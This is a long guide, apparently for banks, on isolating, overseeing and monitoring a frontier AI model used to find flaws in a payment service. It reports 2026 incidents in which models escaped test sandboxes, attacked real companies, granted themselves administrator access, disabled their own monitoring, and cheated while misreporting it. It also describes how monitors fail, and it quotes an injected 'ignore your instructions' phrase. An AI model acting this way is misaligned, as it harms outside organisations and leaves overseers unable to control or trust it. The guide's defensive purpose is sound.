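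The request arrives from Anthropic at the gateway, which records it and adds its cost to the total. The harness checks that the script's target is in scope and that the command does not need an overseer's approval. It then passes the script to the workbench, which runs it under an account with few permissions. The script contacts the copy of the payment service, which accepts the login, debits the wrong customer and sends an order to the stand-in for the payment network. The stand-in records the £50 and confirms the payment. The harness collects the result and returns it to the model through the gateway.

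That last step sends a working exploit and proof of its success out of the bank. None of the layers prevents this, because the model needs the result to continue. Anthropic will also retain a copy. With a hosted model, the environment can stop findings from leaking anywhere else, but the bank has to trust the provider with them.

Suppose the script also tries to download a password-cracking tool from a public website. The lookup fails because the local service has no record of the website's name. If the script contains the website's numerical address instead, the firewall drops the request and alerts the overseers. One attempt may be only an effort to get a tool, but if the model keeps looking for other routes, the harness should pause the run. All of this works only if the engineers have set the firewall correctly, and AI companies have made mistakes with this kind of setting.

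### Who should supply the harness?

A bank can write its own harness, buy one, assemble one from open-source parts or combine several. The Bank of England reported that no single approach seemed complete. The choice affects isolation because it determines where the harness runs, what it connects to and how much of it the bank can inspect.

A harness built in-house is the easiest to confine because the bank's engineers know every connection it makes. But they also have to document and maintain it, and a neglected harness may have flaws. The bank can also inspect open-source harnesses, but these often depend on many other packages, and some send usage reports to their developers unless the bank turns this off.

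A vendor's harness may run on the vendor's machines, which adds a second outside connection. The Bank of England heard that some scanning products were opaque and might use several models. A bank with permission to send code to Anthropic could then unknowingly send it to a second AI company. The bank should ask the vendor to run the product inside the test environment with only one outside address open. If the product does not work that way, the bank should use a different tool for the trial.

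Combining harnesses can improve isolation because each agent needs less access. For example, an agent that only reads code doesn't need access to the running payment service. The British government teams in *When AI leaves the lab* also got their strongest results by giving models narrow tasks in a structured process. However, the software that coordinates the agents can usually reach all of them, so whoever takes it over controls the whole trial. This software should run in the control zone, and no agent should be able to change its settings.

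Agents can also mislead one another. One agent might read a comment hidden in an open-source file, such as "ignore your instructions", and repeat it in a report to the next agent. The six agencies recommend using separate agents for different functions and strictly controlling what passes between them. Whichever harness the bank chooses, it should run the gateway, firewall, logs and stop control itself, so that a fault in the harness does not disable them.

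### How closely should the copy resemble the bank?

The Bank of England says that placing a powerful model close to a realistic version of a firm's systems may reveal weaknesses earlier, but also increases the harm that misuse or unexpected behaviour could do. It says the right balance depends partly on how mature the firm's controls are and how confident the firm is in human oversight. A bank running its first trial has little evidence of either, so it should start with a simple copy of its systems and make later copies more realistic as it learns which controls work.

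A test copy can be realistic and still separate from the live system. AISI's copy of its platform was completely independent of the live one and contained no real data, but it had the same defences. The flaws the models found in it applied equally to the live platform. However, AISI had defined its platform in code, which makes a faithful copy much easier to build. Few banks could do the same for a ledger that several generations of programmers have altered.

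Many banks still keep that ledger on a mainframe, a large central computer that is expensive to duplicate. Renting time on another mainframe is also expensive. Setting aside part of the live one is cheaper, but the model's target then shares hardware with the real ledger, which is risky when the model looks for ways out. Larkfield instead uses a stand-in that returns prepared balances. The model can attack everything in front of the ledger, but the test will miss any flaw in the ledger itself. The bank can at least have the model read the ledger's code separately.

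Realistic data volumes are easier to provide. Some flaws appear only when the system is busy, such as when two withdrawals reach the same account within a few thousandths of a second and both are checked against the full balance. Larkfield's 5,000 invented customers, mostly idle, would rarely trigger such a flaw. The engineers could write a program to make these customers spend, save and transfer money at the rate of a busy payday. They could also generate 900,000 customers for a later run, since invented ones cost almost nothing.

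The copy also lacks the people who defend the live bank, but it can include their detection tools. When AISI included detection tools in its test, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system noticed some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. A bank should include copies of its own tools to find out what they miss. Only a live test can show whether its analysts would act on the alerts.

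Links to other institutions are the hardest to reproduce. Larkfield's engineers wrote the stand-in for the payment network from its manual and their own experience, so it behaves as they believe the network does. If they are wrong about how the network treats a duplicate payment, the stand-in will contain the same mistake as the payment software, and the test will pass. They can reduce this risk by comparing the stand-in with records of real exchanges, including failed ones, in a place the model cannot access. The network's operator may also offer a test service, but connecting an agent to it would mean attacking the operator's machines. Larkfield would need the operator's permission and a second named address in the firewall. For a first trial, it is safer to have a person replay the model's successful attacks on the test service, if the operator agrees.

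## How test environments have failed and how to check one

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in the barrier around them. In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. A bank has to guard against both kinds of failure, and some precautions work against only one.

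### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn vulnerabilities into working exploits. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests to see their full ability (OpenAI, 2026).

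The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared package service. Unlike Larkfield's package store, this service could fetch files from outside. The models found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet. They then searched Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for material about their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the platform's live systems, took working credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services.

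OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The warnings began on 8 May, when an agent tried to get out through the package service, according to OpenAI's technical report. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When the package service failed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, closed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

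Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July, after an alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model had also found a key left behind by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access. Larkfield rebuilds its machines after every run to remove such leftovers.

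OpenAI shut down the benchmark and removed the package service from the test environment. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls and has expanded its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### An internet connection left open

Anthropic, Meta and Google all used Irregular, an outside testing company, to measure how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. In a typical exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the filters that protect the public versions, which Anthropic says is standard for such tests.

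Anthropic's prompts said that the model had no internet access. In fact it did, because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The consequences differed between exercises:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
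- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the repository removed it about an hour later, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

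Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after OpenAI's announcement led it to search its own records. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Its search of 141,006 runs missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which Anthropic found in August and disclosed on 9 September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person.

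Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. It also promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model stopped after identifying the companies as real. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly took no information. Irregular says it told the AI companies about the problem in late July, about two months after the incidents. Google contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

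Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario in which a fictional company's name matched a real web address. But Anthropic's three July incidents came from three different scenarios, so a better name would not have prevented them all. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup with its customers and to recheck invented names before each run.

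### Which controls address which cause

| Control | If someone leaves a connection open | If the model finds an unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testing outside connections before each run | Finds the mistake | Finds nothing, because the barrier still seems to work |
| A separate firewall | Blocks traffic when another setting is wrong | Can contain an agent that has taken over a test machine |
| Fewer shared services | Leaves fewer settings to get wrong | Gives the model fewer programs to attack |
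| Stronger virtual machines and prompt patching | Does little | Makes an escape harder |
| Network alarms and decoy credentials | Can reveal the first unexpected connection | Can reveal an escape that nobody thought possible |
| A fast stop | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Setup errors are much easier to prevent than unknown flaws. An engineer can check for an open connection in minutes but cannot check for a flaw that nobody has found. The defence against unknown flaws is to assume that one layer will fail and make sure the next does not depend on it. Larkfield's virtual machines should count as only one layer. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine could not contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

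Deliberate internet connections also need care. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which AISI intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems.

### Why telling a model that it is in a simulation does not contain it

A statement in a prompt does not close a network connection, and a false one can make matters worse by giving the model an innocent explanation for whatever it finds. When Mythos 5 came across real internet domains, it described them as part of a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

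Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results from that run, each in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real.

Researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. An unambiguous statement that the address was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

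Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack.

Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Such instructions help, but their effect fades quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Larkfield's prompt therefore lists the permitted targets, forbids everything else and tells the model to stop and report if it reaches anything unexpected. The harness repeats these instructions throughout the run, and the firewall enforces the limits.

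### Reckless models or poor containment?

The developers say that their models pursued narrow tasks too hard. OpenAI first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, which is still a narrow aim. In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

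Critics put more weight on containment. *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, which McKerchar wrote for the security company Sophos, describes the OpenAI case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. In a letter, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls such misconfigurations unacceptable, asks for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure, and warns that a future model could compromise financial systems.

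The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, and believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. The case against OpenAI is different because it restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package service, which is harder to excuse than missing an unknown flaw. The critics' explanation is more useful for planning a trial, because a bank cannot retrain the model it rents.

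### How closely a bank's trial resembles these tests

A bank that uses a public model with its safeguards on is much safer than these testers were. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its usual product harness and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests.

Larkfield cannot rely on either protection because it has reduced safeguards, its own harness and a prompt that tells the model to attack. Anthropic's rules for outside testers do not apply to customers using safeguarded models, but the company is preparing similar practices for organisations with Mythos 5.

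Larkfield's question may also have no answer, because its payment service may have no flaw that allows a theft. The model would then be in the same position as the agents on ExploitGym, which included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. OpenAI considers them a major reason why the models started probing their surroundings.

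Larkfield's smaller scale is an advantage. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with far more time to reason than its products allow, while Larkfield plans a few dozen runs of at most eight hours. But an escape could do more damage at a bank. Irregular's exercises contained only fictional secrets, whereas Larkfield's environment holds the code that protects 900,000 customers.

### Checks before the first run

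First, a reviewer who did not build the environment should list every service the workbench can reach, then everything those services can reach. OpenAI's barrier failed at this second step. The reviewer should also try to connect from the workbench to an outside server that Larkfield owns, so that nobody else is affected if the connection succeeds. Anthropic recommends verifying the isolation before every evaluation, and Larkfield automates the connection test so that it can be repeated before each run.

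Larkfield's stand-ins have the same names as the real systems, so if the isolation failed, a model using the payment network's name could reach the real network. The reviewer should confirm which address each name points to and check that the firewall blocks the real addresses. Machines with invented names can use the ending ".test", which the internet's naming rules reserve for testing.

Next, people should try to get out of the sandbox. Larkfield gives two experienced testers the model's account for three days. It then gives them full control of the workbench, since a model might gain that too. The testers attack the package store, the gateway and the log store as well as the firewall, and stop as soon as they succeed.

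Anthropic also recommends having the model examine the configuration and then try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment. Larkfield should do this only after its own testers have failed to escape. It should also ask Anthropic whether its approval covers the exercise, because the model may attack another company's virtual-machine software.

Next, the engineers plant decoy credentials, which have no legitimate use and raise an alarm when anyone tries them. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. Decoys are useful because, according to Irregular, most existing monitoring tools flag the attacks a model is supposed to make, which makes the few that matter hard to spot. For the same reason, Larkfield should not put decoys in the payment service, where the model has permission to look for passwords. Instead, it plants a false login for the firewall's control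 panel on the workbench, and an engineer uses it once to check that the alarm works. A model may recognise a decoy and leave it alone, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the run is safe.

The model also needs an acceptable way to finish. Anthropic tells testers to confirm that a task is solvable, but Larkfield cannot do that without already knowing of a flaw. Instead, Larkfield tells the model in the prompt that a documented failure to find a theft is a valid result, and includes a command in the harness to end the task. The Opus 4.6 incident shows why Larkfield should test that command too.

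Finally, the bank rehearses its response to an escape. Late on a Friday afternoon, the head of security announces that the model has reached a supplier's server. An overseer has to use the stop control, engineers have to preserve the frozen machines, and somebody has to call the supplier, Anthropic and the financial supervisor. The bank may find that the supplier's emergency number goes to a sales office, or that staff are not allowed to call the supplier without a lawyer and the lawyer has left for the day.

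These delays occur in real incidents. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations on the Monday, except for one that it still had not reached by Thursday. Larkfield gives itself one hour to make the first call. It also decides in advance that any unexplained contact with an outside system ends the run, so that its staff don't have to argue about whether to stop during an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

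### What 50 clean runs prove

Suppose Larkfield completes 50 runs without an escape. If the chance of an escape in each run is *p*, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^50, which equals 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. Larkfield can therefore be 95% confident only that the escape rate is below about 6% per run. If the rate were 6%, it should expect three escapes in the next 50 runs.

A shortcut called the rule of three is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs, which here gives 3 ÷ 50 = 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 clean runs, which could cost up to £60,000 under Larkfield's cap of £200 per run.

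At Irregular, the test environment's internet connection was open, but the models rarely used it to attack anyone. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so even 300 runs would probably not have revealed the fault. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, 50 runs would all be clean 99.5% of the time. Trying to open a website from the test machine would have been a far better check.

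The calculation also assumes that the runs are similar and independent. Irregular's incidents usually came late, often after hundreds of turns, so 50 half-hour runs reveal little about an eight-hour one. OpenAI's runs were not independent, because an agent that found a way out could pass the method to the others. Larkfield's clean rebuilds help keep runs independent, as long as no shared service carries messages between them. A run counts as free of escapes only if the bank would have noticed one.

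The estimate no longer holds if the model or task changes, because the escape rate depends on both. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1. A newer model may behave better and still be harder to contain if it can find a flaw that the older one could not. A harder task can raise the rate even with the same model, as the unsolved ExploitGym tasks did. If Larkfield switches from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2, or from reading code to attempting thefts, it should repeat the checks and restart the count from zero.

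## Overseeing staff and the model during the trial

The bank has to supervise its staff as well as the model. The model may break the rules to finish its task, and the staff control a powerful attacking tool. The testers also want the model to succeed, so they are poor judges of when to stop it. At Larkfield, other people can read the same records as the testers and end a run without their agreement.

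### Who does what

The FCA suggests that firms ask who owns decisions about using frontier AI in their security work. At Larkfield, that is the chief operating officer, who approves the rules, accepts the remaining risk and decides whether a stopped trial may restart. The chief operating officer watches a practice run before signing anything. According to A&O Shearman's *BoE, FCA and HMT joint statement on AI frontier models*, the UK authorities also want firms to consider whether they have appropriate insurance. The chief operating officer therefore asks the insurer whether the policy covers damage to another company's systems.

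| Role | At Larkfield | Main job | Access to logs | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Chief operating officer | Approves the rules and any restart | Full | Yes |
| Test team | Two testers and two payment engineers | Writes the prompts and runs the harness | Full, but cannot change them | Yes |
| Overseers | Two security specialists on each shift | Watch the run and approve risky actions | Full, but cannot change them | Yes |
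| Live security team | The staff who defend the real bank | Watches for trial traffic on live systems | Firewall and gateway records | Yes |
| Provider contact | A named person at Anthropic | Handles suspected misuse of the account | What Anthropic retains, under its own rules | By suspending the account |
| Supervisor contact | The bank's usual supervisor | Receives emergency notices | None | Through the bank |

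If the testers were the only people who could read the logs, one of them could hide a theft or, in good faith, explain away a warning. Testers expect strange behaviour from a model they have told to attack, and each stopped run delays them by a day. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym test could continue despite an alarm.

Overseers can be too independent, though. Firms told the FCA that they valued keeping cyber expertise, ownership of risk and the authority to decide close together. An overseer in a distant compliance department who cannot read a script would approve almost anything. Larkfield's overseers sit in the same room as the testers but report to the head of security, while the testers report to the head of engineering. Overseers cannot write prompts, so they cannot misuse the model alone either.

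The live security team needs the trial's timetable and the addresses of the test machines. Without them, analysts might mistake the trial for an attack or, worse, dismiss a real attack as part of the trial. The test machines should never appear on the live network, so the team treats any traffic from them there as an emergency.

The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* describes a forum, launched in July 2026, where the largest UK institutions can also compare experiences with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC. Larkfield is probably too small to join.

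### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are written limits on what the model and the testers may do, where and when. The Bank of England lists them among the controls firms can build into a harness, along with approval workflows and limits on when people can get access. Firms told the FCA that they require human approval for higher-risk actions. Neither authority says which actions count as higher-risk, so Larkfield has drawn up its own list.

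| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading the supplied code or sending ordinary requests to the copy | Allowed |
| Testing a suspected flaw for the first time, with up to £100 of invented money | Allowed |
| Using a working exploit to go further | One overseer approves each use |
| Changing permissions or creating an account in the copy | One overseer approves |
| Opening a new connection between machines in the environment | An overseer and a payment engineer approve |
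| Adding a target or an outside address | An overseer and the head of security approve, and only between runs |
| Attacking the harness, gateway, firewall, package store or logs | Forbidden |

The first test of a flaw needs no approval because the model has to try many guesses, most of which will fail, and a test such as a £50 transfer between invented customers does no harm. Once a guess works, the model can get into the system, and its next step could reach parts that nobody expected.

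An overseer must stop the run if the model attempts a forbidden action, repeats an action that an overseer has refused, tries a decoy password or makes unexplained contact with an outside system. The run also stops if the logs fail or if no overseer is in the room. Anyone on the list can use the stop control without giving a reason first. Nobody may criticise them later for a false alarm, because junior staff would otherwise wait for someone senior to agree.

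### One run from request to stop

On Monday a tester asks to run the model on Tuesday. The model has already found that the payment service may debit the wrong customer, and the tester wants to know whether a thief could take more than the daily limit. The request includes the model version, the targets, a £200 budget and the hours, nine to five. The tester copied the target list from an old proposal, and an overseer notices that it includes the mortgage system. The overseer removes that system from the list, and the head of security approves the rest of the request.

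At 9.40 on Tuesday the model repeats the £50 theft. It then submits a script for approval that would use the same exploit to take £9,000. The overseer reads the script, confirms that both accounts are invented and approves the script for one use. The payment service refuses the transfer because the amount exceeds the limit.

At 11.15 the model requests permission to give its customer account the powers of a payments clerk, who can raise limits. The overseer asks the tester how a real thief would get those powers. The tester points to a flaw in the page where staff manage accounts, and the overseer approves the request. This time the £9,000 payment goes through.

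At 13.50 the model requests a connection to the log store to check whether the theft left a trace. A thief would want to know this, but the log store is not a target, so the overseer refuses. Two minutes later the firewall reports that the workbench has tried to reach the log store three times, and the overseer stops the run.

The tester objects that the model may have started the script before the refusal, and turns out to be right. At 13.45 the model had begun a search for services in the copy and entered too wide a range of addresses. The overseer was still right to stop the run, because nobody could have confirmed that within a minute. Nothing left the environment, so Larkfield makes no emergency calls. The engineers change the harness to reject searches beyond the permitted targets, and the chief operating officer allows a new run on Thursday.

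### Misuse by people

The best-known case of unauthorised access to a restricted model began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord channel got in using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that they also used information from a leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to help them guess where to find the model.

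Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the group had unauthorised access for weeks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published its story. According to VKTR, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, not attacks. A monitor that looks for hacking would have had little to detect in such use, so a provider also has to check who is using the model.

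A bank can make the same mistake by giving a contractor a general account and forgetting to close it. Larkfield gives each person a named account that opens at the start of an approved run and closes at the end. A contractor helping with the stand-ins can use those machines but not the model. The Discord group's method would then fail unless the contractor needed the model, and in that case an overseer would be watching.

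To protect against stolen accounts, Larkfield's staff sign in with a hardware key, a small device that they plug into a company laptop. A thief who has tricked someone into revealing a password can't sign in without the key. The key doesn't stop a thief who takes over the laptop after its owner has signed in, and closing accounts at five o'clock only limits how long that thief can work.

The Anthropic login is a separate risk, because anyone who copied it from the gateway could use the model from elsewhere. Every evening an overseer compares the usage Anthropic recorded on the account with the total in the gateway's log. If Anthropic's figure is higher, somebody may be using the login outside the trial.

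A dishonest tester might try to turn the model on another bank or on a colleague's payroll record. The target list, the firewall and the need for a second approver make that difficult, unless two people conspire. The tester is more likely to watch the model find a way to steal money during an approved test and memorise it. No sign-in device prevents this. Larkfield can make sure that the overseers see every successful exploit when the tester does, so that the tester cannot leave it out of the findings, and can then fix the flaw quickly. Until the flaw is fixed, the bank is relying on background checks and on the tester's fear of being an obvious suspect.

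Providers catch some misuse. Crisanto and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. But they also describe an attacker who used Claude and an OpenAI model to breach nine Mexican government agencies between late December and mid-February. Claude repeatedly questioned the work and asked for evidence of authorisation, but the attacker found ways round these checks. Larkfield's model has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic cannot easily tell a permitted target from a forbidden one. Larkfield should therefore treat Anthropic's monitoring as a backup and agree in advance whom Anthropic will call about a suspicious request.

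### When the model breaks the rules

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). At Larkfield, the model might similarly take a tester's instruction to "clear some disk space" as permission to delete records. The separate log store protects the main copy, but testers should still say which files the model may remove.

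Agents also break rules by cheating, which means meeting the stated goal by a method that their instructions forbid or that defeats the purpose of the task. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

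The differences at the top of the ranking are uncertain, with the range for Opus 5.5 running from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, and it affects the choice of a reserve model. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, so a bank that switches to one mid-trial may need more overseers as well as more computers.

Over 50 runs, a model that cheats in 4.1% of runs has about an 88% chance of cheating at least once, and a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs still has about a 33% chance. Larkfield should therefore expect cheating during the trial, even with one of the better-behaved models.

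Tests of hacking are closer to Larkfield's work. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, five models had to break into simulated systems and find a hidden string of characters, within set rules. All five attempted to cheat. Over 475 runs per model, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026). These rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's figures, because AISI tested older models and included failed attempts to cheat.

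AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, perhaps through genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because it often left out the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

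An overseer should never accept the model's summary as the record of a run. Suppose the model reports that it stole £9,000 and stayed within the rules. If that is true, the stand-in for the payment network should show the payment order, and the firewall should show no attempts to reach forbidden machines. If either record differs from the summary, the overseer should rely on the record.

### What human approval can catch

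Human approval works well when only a few important actions need it. An overseer who receives ten requests in a day can spend ten minutes on each, reading the script and asking what happens if it goes wrong. In the Tuesday run, this kept the model away from the logs as long as the model asked before acting.

Nobody can carefully read everything a model does during a long run. If an eight-hour run contains 3,000 commands and each takes 20 seconds to read, the overseer needs almost 17 hours to review it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that one researcher who analysed the Hugging Face attack concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI. Requiring approval for every command would make oversight worse, because a tired overseer soon approves requests without reading them.

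An agent can also do something serious through steps that each look harmless. For example, it might read a settings file, decode a line of text and log in with the result, gaining administrator access without requesting a permission change. Larkfield's harness therefore requires approval when an account gains new powers, however it gained them. It also shows the overseer the exact command, since the model's description may be incomplete.

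Larkfield also tests its overseers. Once or twice a week, the head of security inserts a request that they should refuse, such as a script with a live address hidden halfway down. The harness will not run it even if they approve it. If an overseer does approve it, the most likely explanation is that the harness is sending too many trivial requests, and the bank should cut those before it blames the person. A request that nobody answers within 15 minutes counts as refused, so the model cannot proceed without approval when the overseer is away.

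### Automatic monitoring and sampling

A second model can check more activity than people have time to review. OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 to monitor its own coding agents. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that by March 2026, after five months, the system had examined tens of millions of runs and flagged about 1,000 with moderate alerts for people to review. Many of those came from deliberate tests, and no run triggered the most serious alert. Few teams could find that many suspicious runs any other way, but the number of alerts does not show how many the monitor missed.

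The system was too slow. According to AiNews, it rated each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and could not yet block an action before it happened, though this was planned. Crisanto and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes for criminal hackers in 2025 to move from their first foothold to other systems. An alert half an hour after a run ends helps investigators but comes too late to contain anything. Larkfield's monitor checks each command before the workbench runs it, which slows the trial slightly.

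Larkfield uses an open-weight model on its own machines as the monitor, because using a second hosted model would mean sending the transcripts and the bank's code to another company. The monitor is weaker than the model it watches and may miss a subtle trick. Text in the transcript, such as a false comment that the head of security has approved a command, could also mislead it. The monitor has no tools and can only hold a command and call an overseer, so its mistakes can cause delays or missed warnings but cannot directly damage anything.

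A model can behave better and still be harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. A monitor should give most weight to the model's actions, since a bank may switch to a model whose written reasoning reveals less.

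Larkfield also needs to know how much its monitor misses. AISI refined its monitor several times and still treats the results as a minimum, and its staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect for certain when an agent takes one. Larkfield borrows this idea for a practice run, in which it leaves an editable copy of the payment record where the model can find it and a hidden program logs any changes. The bank can then count how many changes the monitor and the overseers detected.

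Other agents may copy a cheat even after it has been caught. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. When a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On new problems, the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously exposed to an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose shared record had been empty. If Larkfield's monitor catches a cheat, the overseer should therefore end the run and rebuild the machines. If the overseer only tells the model that the answer does not count, the cheat could spread through notes that other agents read.

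Overseers also read a random sample of the steps that the monitor passed. Sampling is better at finding repeated violations than single ones. If overseers read 5% of the steps, they have a 5% chance of seeing a violation that takes one command, but about a 64% chance of seeing at least part of one that takes 20. If they read 300 steps and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of the steps were bad. In a run of 3,000 commands, almost 30 could still be bad, and a single command can be enough to open a connection.

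## Checking and measuring what the model finds

Larkfield's runs produce 430 reports. Thirty describe flaws that the bank's engineers planted in the copy to see how many the model would find. The other 400 are candidate findings, which are reported flaws that nobody has yet shown to be real. A candidate becomes a confirmed finding once reviewers show that the flaw is real. Reviewing the candidates takes much longer than the runs did.

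### From candidate to confirmed finding

A reviewer first tries to reproduce the flaw by running the model's script on a freshly built copy of the payment service. One failed attempt is not enough to reject a report. An attack that relies on two withdrawals arriving together might work only once in 50 tries, so the reviewer runs it 200 times, which gives a 98% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

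The reviewer also checks that the script uses the flaw described in the report. CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known flaws, counts an input only if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program and not the patched one (*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, 2026). Similarly, Larkfield's reviewers write a rough fix, such as a line that checks who owns the account, and run the script again. If the money still moves, the report has the wrong cause, and a patch for that cause would leave the bank exposed. *CyberGym* (2025) reports similar mix-ups, in which agents trying to reproduce one flaw sometimes triggered another by accident.

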